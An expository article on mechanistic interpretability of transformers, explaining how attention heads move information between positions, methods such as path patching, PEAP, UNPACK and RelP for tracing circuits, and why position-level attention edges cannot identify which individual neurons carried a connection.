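# The limits of position-level attention tracing and the decomposition of attention heads into neuron-level contributions

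## How attention heads move information between positions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and predicts the next token from the last token's vector. Most of the network processes each token separately. Attention heads are the exception, because they copy information from some positions in the text to others. Even GPT-2 small, a modest model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain trained networks through their internal computations, have long used heads as a starting point because each head produces a table of numbers showing which tokens it connects, although this table leaves out a good deal.

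### The residual stream

A token's place in the sequence is its position. In the models that generate text, position $t$ can draw on positions up to and including $t$, never on later ones. The model first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, which has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the view of this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by multiplying it with a matrix and write to it by addition, so at any depth

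$$x_t = \text{embedding}_t + \sum \text{outputs of earlier heads at } t + \sum \text{outputs of earlier MLP layers at } t.$$

Anything that contributed a term to this sum is a writer. Because the sum is exact and later layers read it through matrices, an analyst who recorded all the terms can follow each one forward separately. The terms can't be recovered from the vector alone, though, and many writers share its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, then, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions.

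The MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) alternate with the attention layers and hold the neurons. At each position separately, neuron $u$ takes the dot product of $x_t$ with its own input direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and adds its output direction to the stream in proportion:

$$a_u = g(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x_t), \qquad \text{MLP output} = \sum_u a_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u.$$

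The number $a_u$ is the neuron's activation. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "neuron" for these values after the nonlinearity. This is a sensible rule, because using the word for other things causes much confusion about attention. A neuron reads and writes at a single position, so if a neuron that fired on the fifth token influences one on the twelfth, the influence has passed through at least one attention head.

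### One head in full

A head has four matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each shrink a residual-stream vector to a short one of length $d_{\text{head}}$ (often 64 or 128), and $W_O$ expands a short vector back to full size. Suppose the head is computing its output at a destination position $t$. For every source position $s$ up to $t$ it forms an attention score:

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

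The vector $W_Q x_t$ is the query and depends only on the destination; $W_K x_s$ is the key and depends only on the source. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

$$\alpha(t,s) = \frac{e^{\text{score}(t,s)}}{\sum_{s' \le t} e^{\text{score}(t,s')}}.$$

Finally the head collects a value vector $W_V x_s$ from each source, weights it, and writes the total at the destination:

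$$\text{output}(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha(t,s)\, W_O W_V x_s.$$

If three sources have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first source loses more than a third of its weight even though its score stays the same.

A layer runs many heads in parallel. The usual code stacks their short outputs and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own $W_O$ and adding up the results, so each head's contribution can be considered separately. They also show that the four matrices matter only in pairs. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from a source if it attends there. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends.

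The separation between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to the earlier "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to the destination word, the head must also promote the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

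A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that a head moved much information. When nothing in the text matches a head's query, the head often puts its weight on a default token, whose value vector tends to be small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before displaying it.

Real models complicate these equations in two ways. They normalise the residual stream before each layer, which is a fixed linear map only if the scaling factor is treated as constant. Many also use rotary position embeddings, which make the query and key matrices depend on position, so attention scores reflect the distance between tokens, which is not represented in the residual stream.

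### Heads that feed other heads

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that earlier heads have already written to. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes how those earlier heads affect it. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so the query $W_Q x_t$ is the sum of $W_Q c$ over all contributions $c$ written at that position, and keys and values decompose in the same way. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one in three ways. In Q-composition, its output at the destination changes the later head's query. In K-composition, its output at the source changes the key. In V-composition, its output at the source becomes part of what the later head moves.

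V-composition is the simplest to reason about. If a head that always copies from the previous token feeds another head of the same kind, the two behave like a single head that copies from two tokens back. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and the heads can't be merged in this way.

The standard example of K-composition is the induction head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and, a sentence later, ends with "Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the textbook mechanism, an early head at the position of "Sally" attends one token back and writes into the residual stream at its own position that the previous token was "Aunt". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Aunt" forms a query that matches keys containing this information,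 attends to "Sally", and copies the name forward. The induction head's attention table shows the link from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" but not the earlier head that the link depends on.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how attention heads move information between positions in a small two-layer model without MLPs. They later found a bug in their library, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

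Q-composition appears in indirect object identification, a well-studied task in which the model must complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". In 2023, Wang and colleagues mapped the heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Some of these heads respond to the repetition of "Bob" and write at the last position. Their output enters the queries of the heads that copy a name into the answer, making those heads attend less to "Bob".

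### Measuring what matters

Researchers can find out which parts of a model matter for an output by estimating their effects or by changing their activations. Attribution estimates a unit's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if that activation changed. The product is the unit's exact contribution if everything downstream is linear. Otherwise, it is an approximation that holds for small changes. In ablation, researchers replace an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and run the rest of the model to measure the effect on the output. In patching, they replace it with the same unit's activation on a different prompt, such as one in which all the names are different.

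Interventions change the model's behaviour directly, so they are stronger evidence, but they take more compute. Ferrando and colleagues note that an automated search by patching needs one run of the model for each connection it tests, while a gradient-based method scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass. Interventions can also mislead because of self-repair. When a researcher removes one component, later ones sometimes change what they do to compensate, which makes the removed component look less important than it was.

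In this literature, a circuit is a subset of a model's components that together account for some behaviour. The circuit described by Wang and colleagues has 26 heads. Its faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains after ablating everything outside it.

### Neurons or features

Heads and whole MLP layers are coarse units. Neurons are finer, but many neurons in language models respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) instead uses features from a sparse dictionary. These come from training a second, wider network to reproduce some of the model's activations while using only a few of its own units on any input. Each unit then represents a direction in the model's activations, and these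 directions often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". The second network is called a sparse autoencoder if it reproduces its own input, and a transcoder if it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A transcoder can replace the layer.

Features make the OV and QK circuits easier to describe. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah writes that a previous-token head turns a feature X at one position into a feature "the previous token was X" at the next, and a copying head turns X into "say X".

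Sparse autoencoders require an extra round of training for every model, and they fail to reproduce some of the model's activations. Neurons have neither problem, and the case against them may have been overstated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse as sparse-autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. The arithmetic of attention is the same for neurons and features, since each adds a direction to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

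### What "which neurons" can mean

Suppose tracing has shown that position $s$ influenced position $t$, and someone asks which neurons carried the connection. The natural reading concerns the MLP neurons at the two ends. Neuron $u$ at the source adds $a_u w^{\text{out}}_u$ to the stream. A head moves it, and neuron $v$ at the destination reads the result. Through one head, $u$ therefore adds

$$a_u \;\alpha(t,s)\; \left(w^{\text{in}}_v \cdot W_O W_V\, w^{\text{out}}_u\right)$$

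to the input of $v$. Adding this up over every writer at the source, and over every head in between, gives one number for the influence of position $s$ on neuron $v$, and adding up over readers as well gives a position-level edge. Going back is impossible. Three source neurons that contribute 5, −3 and 1 produce the same total as three that contribute 1 each, and in the former case one neuron is working against the other two.

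The question of which neurons carried the information can also refer to components inside the head. Everything the head moves passes through a value vector of 64 or 128 entries (here called head coordinates), and the expression above splits exactly into one term for each entry. Some authors call these entries "attention neurons", but unlike MLP neurons, they have no nonlinearity acting on each one separately, and Elhage and colleagues think it does not really make sense to look at them individually. A list of MLP neurons and a list of head coordinates can therefore both be complete answers for the same connection, with the same total, even though they share no members.

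Both answers take the weight $\alpha(t,s)$ as given. Ameisen and colleagues do so explicitly: they freeze attention, treating the weights from one run of the model as constants, and acknowledge that their graphs then account for the information that moved between positions but not for why the model moved it. Why the head attended there at all is a separate question with different neurons in the answer. Splitting both the query and the key into writers gives

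$$\text{score}(t,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{c \text{ at } t}\; \sum_{c' \text{ at } s} (W_Q c)\cdot(W_K c').$$

Each term in the attention score corresponds to a pair of components, one that writes to the destination position and one that writes to the source. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the induction head moves the name, which the token's own embedding already supplies. The head attends to that position because a different component wrote information there about the preceding "Aunt". A list of the neurons whose output the head moved could be accurate and still omit that information.

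Kamath and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the frozen-attention graphs, concede that the omission makes those graphs useless for many prompts, because where the heads attended is the crux of the computation. As late as 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that the field lacks tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. The formula for the attention score is exact and short, but splitting a score into contributions from pairs of neurons produces too many terms to examine one by one. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small receives the output of 33,792 MLP neurons at each position, so a single score has more than a billion neuron pairs.

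## What tracing by query, key and value between positions shows and what it leaves out

To complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", GPT-2 small has to detect that "Bob" occurs twice and then copy the other name to the end, so information must move between positions more than once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this. Many later tracing methods use this circuit as a reference for checking their results, even though it contains no neurons.

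### The indirect object circuit

In the example, most of the relevant computation happens at the positions of "Alice" (the indirect object), the first "Bob", the second "Bob" and the final "to". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates. On 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' logits (the raw scores the model gives each possible next token) was 3.56.

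They used path patching to find the heads responsible, starting at the output and working backwards. Path patching replaces a head's output only along the paths from that head to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the queries of a later head. The replacement outputs came from prompts with three unrelated names. If the logit gap fell sharply, the connection mattered.

The first heads found were three "name movers", which act at the final position, attend to "Alice" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy whichever name they attend to. The next were four "S-inhibition" heads, also at the final position, which write into the name movers' queries and push their attention away from "Bob". The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "Bob", and their values carry what earlier heads wrote there. These earlier heads include duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "Bob" to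 the first, and induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "Bob". Previous-token heads feed the induction heads' keys. The circuit therefore contains query, key and value composition.

The S-inhibition heads move both the identity of the repeated name and a pointer to where it first occurred. When Wang and colleagues set the two signals against each other, the pointer had the larger effect. An attention table for these heads would show a link from "to" back to the second "Bob", but not that the information moved includes a location.

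The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit gap when everything outside it was ablated, but it did worse on stricter tests. Knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the gap by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else took over the copying. A greedy search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits out of 3.56.

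Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their circuit. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these layers together made the model unable to do the task. So the neurons in these layers supply something necessary that the circuit doesn't describe. Path patching also counts a route from one head through an MLP to another head as part of the direct connection between the two heads. If some neurons transform the signal on the way, the traced connection doesn't show it.

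### Why position had to be added to automatic search

Wang and colleagues assigned heads to positions by hand. Most of the automatic methods that followed ignored positions and gave each connection between components one score for the whole text, adding up its effects at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) showed that this causes two kinds of error. A connection with a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another adds up to zero and is left out of the circuit, although it may be the most important one at both positions. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

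They measured both errors on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between a ranking that allows cancellation and one that doesn't, but by only 3.9% when the same ranking was computed on different subsets of the data. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each connection separately at each position. For a head that connects a source position to a destination position, it replaces one vector at a time (the source's value, the source's key or the destination's query) with its counterpart from a contrasting prompt. It then recomputes the head's output, including the softmax, and multiplies the change by the gradient of the task metric. On a task where the model must complete a second year so that it is later than the first ("The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17"),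 PEAP produced circuits that were about as faithful as position-blind circuits and had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Positions are easy to line up when every prompt follows the same template. For prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" could both count as the subject. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, which restricts the method to fairly uniform datasets.

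PEAP was an advance, but the nodes in its graphs are embeddings, whole attention heads, whole MLP layers and logits. Summing over the neurons of a layer has the same problem as summing over positions, because large positive and negative contributions can cancel.

### UNPACK's single formula for heads and MLPs

UNPACK, by Chen and colleagues, goes further towards neurons than most methods of this family. It needs one forward pass, with no patching, gradients or extra training. It starts from the observation that a head and an MLP layer can both be written in the same form:

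$$\text{output} = \phi(S)\,U = \sum_i \phi(S)_i\, U_i.$$

A set of scores $S$ passes through a nonlinear function $\phi$, and the results weight a set of vectors $U$. The symbols stand for different things in the two cases:

| | Attention head | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$ | softmax | ReLU or GELU |
| $S$ | attention scores | the neurons' inputs |
| $U$ | what the head would move from each source | the neurons' output directions |
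| entries $i$ | source positions | neurons |

The last row matters most for finding neuron-level contributions. An MLP layer's sum has one term per neuron. A head's sum has a similar form but is much coarser, because it has one term per source position, and each $U_s = W_O W_V x_s$ already combines everything that embeddings, heads and neurons have written at that position.

UNPACK works backwards from the predicted token. In the example, it first measures how much each component's output at the final position favours "Alice" over "Bob". It then propagates this number, called the component's credit, back through the model by repeating a two-stage procedure.

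In the first stage, UNPACK divides a component's credit among its entries. For a name mover head, the entries are source positions, and each gets credit in proportion to how much the vector that the head moves from that position points in the relevant direction. For an MLP layer, the entries are neurons, and the same rule applies. At the first step, the relevant direction is the difference between the two names' output vectors. Further back, it is what the sublayer (all the heads of one layer, or one MLP layer) wrote.

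The second stage asks which earlier components were responsible for each entry. For a neuron, these are the components whose outputs fed its input. For a source position in a head, UNPACK splits the credit into three equal parts:

- The K part goes to components that wrote at the source, in proportion to what they added to the attention score through the key.
- The Q part goes to components that wrote at the destination, in proportion to what they added to the score through the query.
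- The V part goes to components that wrote at the source, in proportion to their share of the value vector.

Each of those components then goes through the same two stages, until all the credit is assigned to token embeddings. In the example, a name mover's V part leads to the name "Alice". Its Q part leads to the S-inhibition heads and, through their values, to the second "Bob". Every complete path has a sign, a size and a label for each step. A token's total credit is the sum of the paths that start at it.

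Dividing each contribution by the total can make credit explode when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose two components contribute 4 and −3 to a total of 1. They then receive 4 and −3 times the credit that arrived, and such factors compound over many steps. Chen and colleagues therefore don't let the denominator fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 5.6 here. The shares become 0.71 and −0.54, so only 0.18 of the credit that arrived is passed on. This keeps the procedure stable but loses most of the credit wherever large contributions cancel.

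An earlier version of the paper tested this setting on ten prompts. With no floor, "Alice" outranked the second "Bob" on only half of them. With a floor of 0.2 or more, it outranked both mentions of "Bob" on every prompt.

That version also offered six variants of the method, based on three choices. Credit at a head could go back through keys alone or through queries, keys and values. Credit at an MLP could go neuron by neuron, or to earlier components according to the overall size of what they fed into the layer. The first stage could use attention weights and activations alone, or take into account what the component wrote. Taking the component's output into account requires individual neurons, so it can't be combined with the overall-size rule, which leaves six of the eight combinations. The keys-only variants could not have credited the S-inhibition heads for their effect on the name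 movers, since that effect runs through queries.

The current version uses all three branches (query, key and value), works neuron by neuron and takes the written output into account. Chen and colleagues say the scores follow from two structural assumptions, the linearity of the residual stream and the shared form above. They acknowledge that the floor and the projection onto the written output are additional choices, but report stable results across the settings they tried. The equal split between query, key and value looks like another such choice, because the shared form doesn't imply that the three matter equally in a head.

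### What UNPACK recovers

On GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovers the three connections in Wang and colleagues' circuit and assigns each to the correct branch. It also ranks highly some first-layer components that path patching didn't pick out. Chen and colleagues suspect that these act like a constant bias. To check, they ran control prompts in which no name repeats. The first-layer components stayed among the top-ranked components on both sets of prompts, whereas those known from path patching appeared there much less often on the control prompts. This is a reasonable diagnosis, but it needs matched control prompts built by hand, which a single-pass method would ideally avoid. They couldn't repeat the check on the year-completion task because it has no such control.

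The token credits were tested by deleting input tokens from 300 ordinary sentences, starting with the highest-credit tokens in one run and the lowest-credit tokens in another. The more the two resulting probability curves differ, the better the ranking. The area between the curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, −0.001 for a random ranking, and 0.066 and 0.049 for two established attribution methods based on relevance propagation.

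The second "Bob" should have two opposing effects. Its presence makes "Bob" more likely, since models tend to repeat names, but it also triggers the heads that suppress "Bob". Chen and colleagues separated these effects with control prompts that put a different name in the same slot. That name received 23.9% of the positive credit for predicting itself, which measures copying without suppression. The slot received 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name, which measures the effect of position alone. In the real task, the first "Bob" received 22.2% of the credit for predicting "Bob" and the second only 7.3%, slightly less than the slot receives for an unrelated name. By UNPACK's measure, suppression therefore cancels the entire copying signal. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison has no ground truth, so finding a stronger suppression signal than other methods do doesn't make UNPACK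 better.

The same pattern appears in Pythia, a family of open models. At all five sizes tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention of the name gets more credit than the second, and at three of them the second mention's credit is negative. These credits are for tokens, so they support the idea that larger models use a similar mechanism but don't show which heads carry it out.

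Chen and colleagues also compared their component scores with knockouts. In the earlier version, the scores ranked components within a layer much as the knockouts did, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 for effects on later attention layers and 0.86 to 0.96 for effects on later MLPs. They removed embeddings, whole heads and whole MLP layers. None of these experiments tests whether UNPACK credits the right neurons.

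### Why a position-level edge can't name neurons

With attention frozen, what a neuron $n$ at source position $s$ adds to the input of a later neuron $m$ at destination position $t$ is the single-head product given earlier, summed over heads:

$$E(n \to m) = \sum_h \alpha_h(t,s)\; a_n\, \left(u_m \cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, w_n\right).$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of $n$, $w_n$ its output vector and $u_m$ the input vector of $m$, and the sum runs over all heads $h$ in the layers between the two neurons. (Routes that pass through two heads in succession add further terms.)

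GPT-2 small has 132 attention heads between a neuron in its first layer and one in its last. The first MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so the position-level edge from $s$ to $m$ combines 405,504 terms from that layer alone, and nobody can recover the individual terms from their total.

One might hope to do better by reporting two sets of totals, one for heads and one for neurons. This isn't enough either, as a small case with two heads and two neurons, A and B, shows. Each cell gives what one neuron contributes to the input of $m$ through one head:

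| | A | B | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Split one:** head 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| head 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| neuron total | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| **Split two:** head 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| head 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| neuron total | 5 | −2 | 3 |

In both splits, the edge is 3, heads 1 and 2 contribute 1 and 2 respectively, and neurons A and B contribute 5 and −2. But most of A's signal goes through head 1 in split one and through head 2 in split two.

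The difference affects what the model does. Suppose an experimenter removes A from the value input of head 1 and changes nothing else. The attention weights stay the same because the keys and queries are untouched. The total falls from 3 to −1 in split one and from 3 to 1 in split two. If $m$ is a ReLU neuron with no other input, it stops firing in the first case and keeps firing in the second.

Ablating whole heads or whole neurons would not show this. With attention fixed, removing all of head 1 leaves 2 in both models, and removing neuron A entirely leaves −2 in both. Every other single-head and single-neuron ablation also gives the same result in the two models, so these experiments cannot determine which head carries which neuron. That requires the full table, or an intervention on one neuron's path through one head.

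In the two-by-two table, the totals leave one value undetermined, because knowing any one cell fixes the other three. The number of undetermined values grows quickly with the size of the table, reaching 402,301 with 132 heads and 3,072 neurons. The totals are sufficient when only one head connects the two positions, because the table then has a single row. But more than one head may connect them. In the indirect object circuit, three name movers share one job and four S-inhibition heads share another.

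UNPACK assigns credit to individual neurons in two steps. It first gives an MLP layer as a whole its share of a head's credit, then divides that share among the layer's neurons by how well each neuron's output aligns with the combined output of a sublayer. The second step ignores what the particular head reads. If two heads in the same layer send credit from the same destination to the same MLP layer at the same source, UNPACK will therefore divide it among the neurons in the same proportions for both, even if one head's value matrix reads only neuron A and the other's reads only neuron B.

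In the example, a rule that gives both heads the same neuron proportions would produce a third table. If it matched all the totals, head 1 would get 5/3 from A and −2/3 from B, and head 2 would get 10/3 from A and −4/3 from B. This table is wrong for both splits. According to it, removing A from head 1's value input leaves 4/3.

Anyone can compute the whole table for a given pair of positions, because every factor in the formula is either a model weight or a value recorded in one forward pass. Position-level methods leave this information out because of which terms they add together. Kamath and colleagues report per-head shares of this kind for features and call them head loadings. The table treats the attention weights as fixed. Dividing up the attention scores as well, as UNPACK's K and Q branches do, raises a separate difficulty, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores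 of all the other positions.

### Two related methods

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace backwards from a prediction in a similar way but follow values only. They freeze attention and split the attention output at a position into one vector per head and source. Each vector's importance depends on how close it comes to the total. For a vector $z$ that forms part of a sum $y$, the closeness is

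$$\max(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\; 0),$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute entries. Dividing by the closeness scores of all the parts gives the importance. They then add up the scores of all the heads that connect the same two positions, and keep the edges above a threshold.

In terms of the table, this method computes something like head totals and then merges them. It has no columns for neurons, since each MLP layer is a single edge. Ferrando and Voita note that MLP layers tend to score as more important than heads because the method doesn't divide MLP layers further. The scores also can't represent suppression, because they are never negative. For example, if two one-dimensional parts of 4 and −3 add up to 1, both are too far from the total and score zero.

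On the indirect object task, the method finds largely the same heads as Wang and colleagues, plus several generic ones that disappear after subtracting the result for control prompts. It took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching search. In Chen and colleagues' deletion test, the method scored 0.084, practically the same as UNPACK. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models process several languages, uses the method together with path patching and reports that it needs no matched pairs of prompts but tends to return larger circuits with more generic components.

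Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, keep heads separate and ask how much each earlier component contributes to a given head's query, key and value. For head $j$ and its key, the share of component $i$ is

$$R^{(K)}_{i\to j} = \frac{\langle \Delta o_i,\; W_K \Delta k_j \rangle}{\langle \Delta r,\; W_K \Delta k_j \rangle}.$$

Here $\Delta o_i$ is the difference in the component's output between two contrasting prompts, $\Delta r$ is the same difference for the whole residual stream, and $\Delta k_j$ is the direction in the head's key space that separates the two possible answers. The shares of all components add up to one. The query and value have analogous formulas.

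They also weight the three channels separately for each head, whereas UNPACK gives each channel a third. To do this, they run each head with all eight combinations of normal and contrasting queries, keys and values, and use Shapley values, a method from game theory that gives each participant its average added contribution. The weights differ a good deal between heads. Queries dominate in name movers, which fits Wang and colleagues' account. Keys dominate in S-inhibition heads, whereas Wang and colleagues found that values mattered most. The disagreement shows that which channel matters depends on the measure. The Shapley weights are based on how a head's own output lines up with the answer, while the path patching measured the effect on the final prediction, which S-inhibition heads influence mostly through other heads.

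The formula for the shares is linear in $\Delta o_i$, so it would also work for single neurons: replacing a whole MLP layer's output with one neuron's would give a row of the table for each head. Saurez and colleagues instead use whole heads and whole MLP layers, and analyse only the final token position. The restriction to the final position matters more, because a head's keys and values come from source positions, so the analysis leaves out most of the components that wrote them. The resulting circuits perform comparably to gradient-based ones, though usually a little worse than those of the best gradient method. For the indirect object task on GPT-2 small, their average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the best gradient method.

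### Where position-level tracing is still useful

Some predictions about a model need only heads and positions. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the circuit works by detecting duplicates, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the name that already occurred twice, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, but the circuit did predict which of the two sentences would cause the errors.

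Position-level tracing also reduces the computation needed for neuron-level analysis. Once it has shown that the three name movers bring "Alice" to the final position, finding the neurons that contributed to what they moved requires considering only those three heads and one source position. In GPT-2 small that leaves about 86,000 neuron-head pairs, which a computer can score and sort from a single forward pass.

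## Circuits of individual MLP neurons with attention held fixed

One way to trace a model's computation through its neurons is to omit the attention heads and connect neurons directly to each other. Arora and colleagues do this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta whose 32 layers each have 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they score how much each neuron contributed to the output, and then to each later neuron. They compute these scores with gradients because there are about 459,000 neurons at every token, and ablating them one at a time would take far too long.

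### Making the model linear for one prompt

Because activation times gradient is exact only in a linear model, Arora and colleagues run the model normally on a prompt and then compute gradients as if three quantities from that run were constants:

- **Normalisation.** Llama divides each residual-stream vector by roughly its root-mean-square size before every layer. They hold the divisor fixed.
- **Attention.** They freeze the attention weights, as Ameisen and colleagues do, so no gradient flows through queries or keys.
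- **The gate.** Llama's activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input $z$ by a number $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. They hold $\sigma(z)$ fixed.

This still doesn't make the MLP layers linear, because a neuron in Llama has two input directions, $g$ and $p$, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \sigma(g\cdot x)\,(g\cdot x)\,(p\cdot x).$$

Suppose $g\cdot x = 2$ and $p\cdot x = 3$. Since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, the activation is $0.88 \times 2 \times 3 = 5.28$. Multiplying input by gradient credits the input with 5.28 through $g$ and another 5.28 through $p$, twice the correct total. The credit doubles again at each MLP layer, so a path through ten layers would get 1,024 times the correct credit. The "half rule" fixes this by dividing the gradient by two at each such product. Arora and colleagues prove that the credits then add up to the correct total.

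Jafari and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and named it RelP, short for relevance patching. A neuron's score is

$$\text{RelP}(u) = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_u},$$

where $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the logit gap between two answers, and $a'_u$ is the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt (or zero, if there is none). One backward pass scores every neuron at every position. Integrated gradients, the more common choice in earlier circuit work, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations and needed ten backward passes in their setup.

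The scores are exact only for the linear copy of the model. If one component supplies half of $g\cdot x$ and half of $p\cdot x$, it gets half the credit, but removing it from the original model halves both factors and cuts the activation by at least three-quarters. So it matters that Arora and colleagues ran their final tests on the original model.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

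The main test uses sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". It covers four sentence types, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each type, Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages, then measured how much of the logit gap between the two verb forms remained on 40 new pairs. They also ablated only the circuit, which should eliminate the gap if the circuit is complete.

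Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features often treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as the "neurons", but each entry mixes the outputs of all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Using neuron activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. RelP closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders, with only about 200 neurons needed for near-perfect results on both measures. This count includes the same neuron twice if it appears at two positions. Activations also outperformed MLP outputs by a similar factor in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

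Arora and colleagues also tried the entries of each attention layer's output vector, which is summed over heads. When they scored components on single prompts without a contrasting partner, MLP activations needed considerably smaller circuits than all the alternatives, including these entries. The high scores for attention outputs were scattered, with a few layers scoring unusually highly. This poor result for attention-output entries is not evidence about individual heads, because the test didn't separate them.

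A circuit of 200 neurons still relies on all 1,024 attention heads to do the task. Only neurons count as components here, so the heads keep running and recompute their attention weights from the altered residual stream. The task is a mild test of frozen attention because the sentences in each set share a template. The verb position probably has to attend to the same place whether the subject is singular or plural, and neurons held at their average activation may be enough to make the heads attend there.

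### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already traced this in one of their own models using learned features. For Llama, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons that are active on almost every input, then kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. From the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

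These groups match the ones in the Anthropic study, but the match is weaker evidence than the steering experiments, because people who knew the expected categories chose 23 neurons out of 257. In the steering experiments, multiplying a group's activations by some factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

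The strongest neuron in the "say a capital" group was neuron 8079 in layer 23, which responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Scaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") for most of the 50 such questions tested. It therefore seems to have a consistent role in the second step, although the experiment doesn't show which heads supplied its input.

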